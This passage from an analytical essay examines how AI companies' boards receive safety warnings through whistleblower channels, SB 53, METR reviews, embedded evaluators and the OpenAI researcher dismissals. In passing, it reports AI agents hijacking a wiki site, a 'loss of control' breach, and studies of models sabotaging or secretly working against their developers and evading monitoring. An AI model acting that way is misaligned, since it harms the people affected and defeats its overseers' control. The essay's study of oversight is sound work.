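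The penalties are also tiny compared with the harm a catastrophe would do, and they come only after it has happened. Suppose a launch would add $20 million to the value of an executive's shares. The largest fine for a false Sarbanes-Oxley certificate is $5 million. Even if she were certain to be investigated, and investigations led to the maximum fine as often as the FCA's closed cases led to a penalty or censure (2 in 30), her expected fine would be about $330,000. Prison or a ban from the industry would frighten her more, but courts rarely impose either.

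Raising the fine would not solve this. An executive who thinks a model might kill thousands of people already has a far better reason than a fine to be careful, and she may still not read page 112. Small penalties are more likely to work if they apply to duties that she can easily carry out and others can easily check before anyone gets hurt, such as reading the analysis, answering the dissent and confirming that the filters are on.

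## How can staff and outsiders get a warning to the board?

Directors usually hear about risk from executives, who may want a launch to go ahead or may not have heard the bad news themselves. For instance, when two OpenAI employees emailed warnings about security, executives answered that testing had to move quickly. A director who relied on those executives would probably never have learned about the warnings.

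Warnings need some filtering because staff at a large AI company raise more concerns than a board could examine, and some are mistaken. Ilya Sutskever's 2023 memo reached OpenAI's outside directors unfiltered, and much of it was second-hand. Directors therefore need ways to receive warnings that executives cannot block, and someone to check those warnings. Employees can report a concern confidentially, call a director, or read the company's risk analysis and object to it. Outsiders can review the analysis or work inside the company for a while, and anyone can go to the press.

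### Reporting a concern at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff report possible breaches of it, anonymously or by name. They can choose between at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and record its findings.

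The board receives a quarterly update on these reports, including those that investigations did not support, so directors can notice if managers keep dismissing the same complaint. If an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly.

Only complaints about the officer are guaranteed to go to a director. An employee who thinks the chief executive broke the policy may have to tell the officer, who approves Risk Reports with him, or another executive, who probably works for him. The channel also covers only breaches of the policy, so an engineer who thinks everyone followed the rules but a Risk Report is wrong would do better to write internal feedback, which goes to the board with the report.

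Quarterly updates can be too slow to warn directors before a launch. Suppose an evaluator notices on 5 May that her team stopped a test too early, and the company plans to release the model on 19 May. She files a report the same day. If the next update is on 30 June, the directors will hear about the problem 56 days after her report and 42 days after the launch. They would hear sooner only if the investigation finished quickly and confirmed a breach.

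An employee could try calling a director directly. Anthropic's policy doesn't provide a way to do that, but it doesn't forbid it either. OpenAI has promised its Safety and Security Committee regular contact with safety staff, which should make such a call less unusual there.

### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

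The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for these employees and give each of them a monthly update on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report. This partly fills the gap in Anthropic's policy, because a qualifying complaint about the chief executive would have to reach the other directors.

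SB 53 still leaves many warnings unprotected. A worry that a new type of model will be harder to monitor may not be specific enough to qualify for protection. The law lists the people to whom employees can report, and outside evaluators such as METR are not among them, so an employee who warns METR first has no clear protection under this law. It may also not cover a product engineer who finds a problem by accident, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities.

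A report to the attorney general can have serious consequences. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, describing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as staff, and normally requires a reply within three months. It also protects people who go public if nobody acts on their report, or if the danger is imminent. It probably gives little protection to people who work in San Francisco.

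US law requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to set up a way for employees to submit complaints about accounting confidentially and anonymously, but it has no such requirement for complaints about AI safety. Anthropic's directors have therefore had to provide a way to report problems such as a suspicious invoice since the company listed its shares in November, but the law doesn't require them to do the same for a suspicious safety test.

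### Two hundred readers

Anthropic shares the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have ordinary clearance. Most of them have no formal role in the decision, but one of them may know something the drafters left out.

Suppose 20 of the 200 read the whole report, and each has a 5% chance of noticing a particular omission and speaking up. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that at least one does so is:

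1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

That is much better than relying on one busy director. But the calculation assumes the readers' judgements are independent, and people who work together often miss the same things. Readers also see the final report only after executives have approved it, so they can correct the next decision more easily than this one.

These employees can also tell whether the public version hides something important. Anthropic must commission an outside review if a report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the report's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions would do so, and an employee needs to persuade only one of them. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, so this rule is more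 likely to matter for its next report.

### What METR's reviews changed

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. The first, a trial run, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that there was a very low risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting against their developers. For its review, METR received internal documents, sent written questions and interviewed key employees.

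METR and Anthropic's internal reviewers agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of its argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with both sets of reviewers led them to substantially revise their account of how a model might cause harm. The exercise also supported changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more honest and easier to monitor. This is good evidence that outside review can contribute to changes in what a company does, although the account is Anthropic's and METR was only one influence. The team did not accept every criticism, and it published the report with some disagreements unresolved.

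METR also examined the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR saw five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarised METR's view of a Risk Report as being that the method was questionable but the risk was low, much like METR's verdict on the pilot. It is unclear what Anthropic changed in response to the 2026 reviews.

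A director should ask about METR's doubts about the method, because a weak argument can lead to the right answer for one model and the wrong one for the next. A director who looked only at the ratings would miss those doubts and conclude that METR had nothing to add.

Reviewers who work from a document tend to miss whatever its authors don't know. Readers of Anthropic's February report could not have learned from it that the biological-weapons filters were missing.

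### Has Anthropic's Trust asked for a review?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can require Anthropic to commission an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, in public or in private. For a formal review, Anthropic must consult the board about the choice of reviewers and obtain the Trust's approval. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there.

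The Trust had not used this power when the August 2026 report came out, and there is no public sign that it has done so since. Anthropic arranged METR's reviews itself, so they are not evidence that the Trust has used the power. It is unclear whether the trustees approved METR as a reviewer.

Under the policy, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to publish their comments. Directors may therefore wait up to 37 days for a second opinion on a decision that executives have already made. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later. That would be a considerable improvement, because directors could use the reviewers' criticism when they question executives.

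### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak after The Information, a news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, reports that security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

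They had been closely involved in the company's most important safety work. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express reports that its research leaders wrote in a public statement that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They did not describe the breach. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

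The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak wrote that managers told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, adding that "talking to METR was my job" (Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says he heard that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove that access, and she says she reported the one sensitive message she opened by mistake.

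Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. An employer has good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and disappearing messages make it impossible to check what somebody shared, but this means outsiders cannot test OpenAI's most serious accusation. The researchers, like the company, have reputations to protect, though they have given a much more detailed account.

On 8 October, Korbak and colleagues published their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor models, write clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, and keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators.

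The evidence of fear comes from the researchers, who say colleagues told them about it. thezvi noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that people at OpenAI were not commenting at all. Fear would explain their silence, but so would ordinary reluctance to discuss a colleague's dismissal. Even if the firings were entirely justified, employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. In the example of the 20 readers, halving each one's chance of speaking up would cut the chance of catching the omission from 64% to about 40%.

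The letter was addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees management. The committee has not replied publicly, though it may have looked into the case privately. OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day, agreeing that the company should work with outside evaluators and keep its models monitorable. The company also sent an internal memo, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

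Balesni had also discussed his work on monitoring with a board member before he was dismissed. Whatever the reason, access to a director does not guarantee that an employee will keep their job.

### Pacing the Frontier

A large group is harder to dismiss than three people. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, staff at several AI companies asked the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could keep up. Wang counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that they were 8–10% of all employees at frontier AI companies. She and her two colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394, more than a quarter of the signatories.

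The signatories addressed a government rather than their own boards, so no board had to respond. Their employers could also welcome the request, since a slowdown that applies to every company doesn't put any one of them behind. A petition puts much less pressure on a company than OpenAI's employees did in 2023, when they demanded Sam Altman's return and could have followed him to Microsoft.

Amodei and Altman both endorsed pacing in September, but other events came between the letter and their endorsements. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face breach in late August. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, called them "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" and resigned days later with a public warning that went viral. The letter probably gave leaders a word for the idea and showed that their own staff supported it, while the breach and the resignation seem to have made the idea urgent.

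Going public has worked in other cases too. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site only after Reuters reported it. But an employee who goes public usually gives up a career at the company, and can reveal details that help an attacker. Anthropic promises that its contracts will not stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In 2024, current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter that the industry lacked whistleblower protections (NBC Los Angeles, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*).

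### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months but belongs to another organisation. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outsiders "employee-like access".

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public without revealing what they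 cover.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a much narrower task.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
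| Accenture | Anthropic | Model tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour | Anthropic pays for the work |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Restrictions on talking to staff and publishing what they say |
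| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Zvi is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners but argues that this falls well short of Altman's promise. None of the four partners will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is what a board would most want to learn from an outsider.

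The rules on conversations are a particular problem for anyone with a warning. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wanted to report her manager in confidence would therefore have to let the company know first. The assessors cannot read the company's internal chat. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

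OpenAI replies that there are no standards for this kind of work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. A year earlier, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it argued that outside assessments protect against blind spots. Assessors will struggle to find blind spots if they can talk freely only to people the company has chosen.

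### Secrets and fees

Companies have reasons to restrict outsiders' access. A stolen model could be dangerous, and a thief might get to it through anyone who has access. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

But some of the most sensitive information is also the most relevant to risk. Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR because it might leak. The dismissed OpenAI researchers were worried about new architectures that would make a model's reasoning impossible to read. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR might notice the effects in its tests, but it would have no right to see the design itself. The company could let two or three cleared evaluators read the design on its premises and report only whether it weakens monitoring.

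Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are a separate problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation and that the two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. An evaluator that does have other business might lose that much more valuable work, as well as the evaluation contract, over a harsh finding. METR is in a stronger position because it has raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but it still depends on the companies for access.

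The White House Accord promises an outside auditor but doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications and disclose conflicts of interest. Her point is sound, though she runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain business from stricter rules.

### Does the board have to answer?

None of these routes requires the directors to reply. SB 53 requires the company to send them certain warnings and to keep the employee who gave the warning informed about the investigation, but not to tell the employee what the directors thought. Anthropic's trustees can request a review and then ignore it. It is unclear whether any of the embedded evaluators can take a finding straight to a director, or would have to publish it without knowing whether a director will read it.

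A board could require its safety committee to answer in writing, within 30 days, any warning from an outside evaluator or from ten or more employees. The answer would state whether the committee agrees and what it will do. Lawyers would probably object that shareholders could use the answer in a lawsuit, and the committee would sometimes have to leave out confidential details. A committee without its own analysts would probably ask management to draft the answer.
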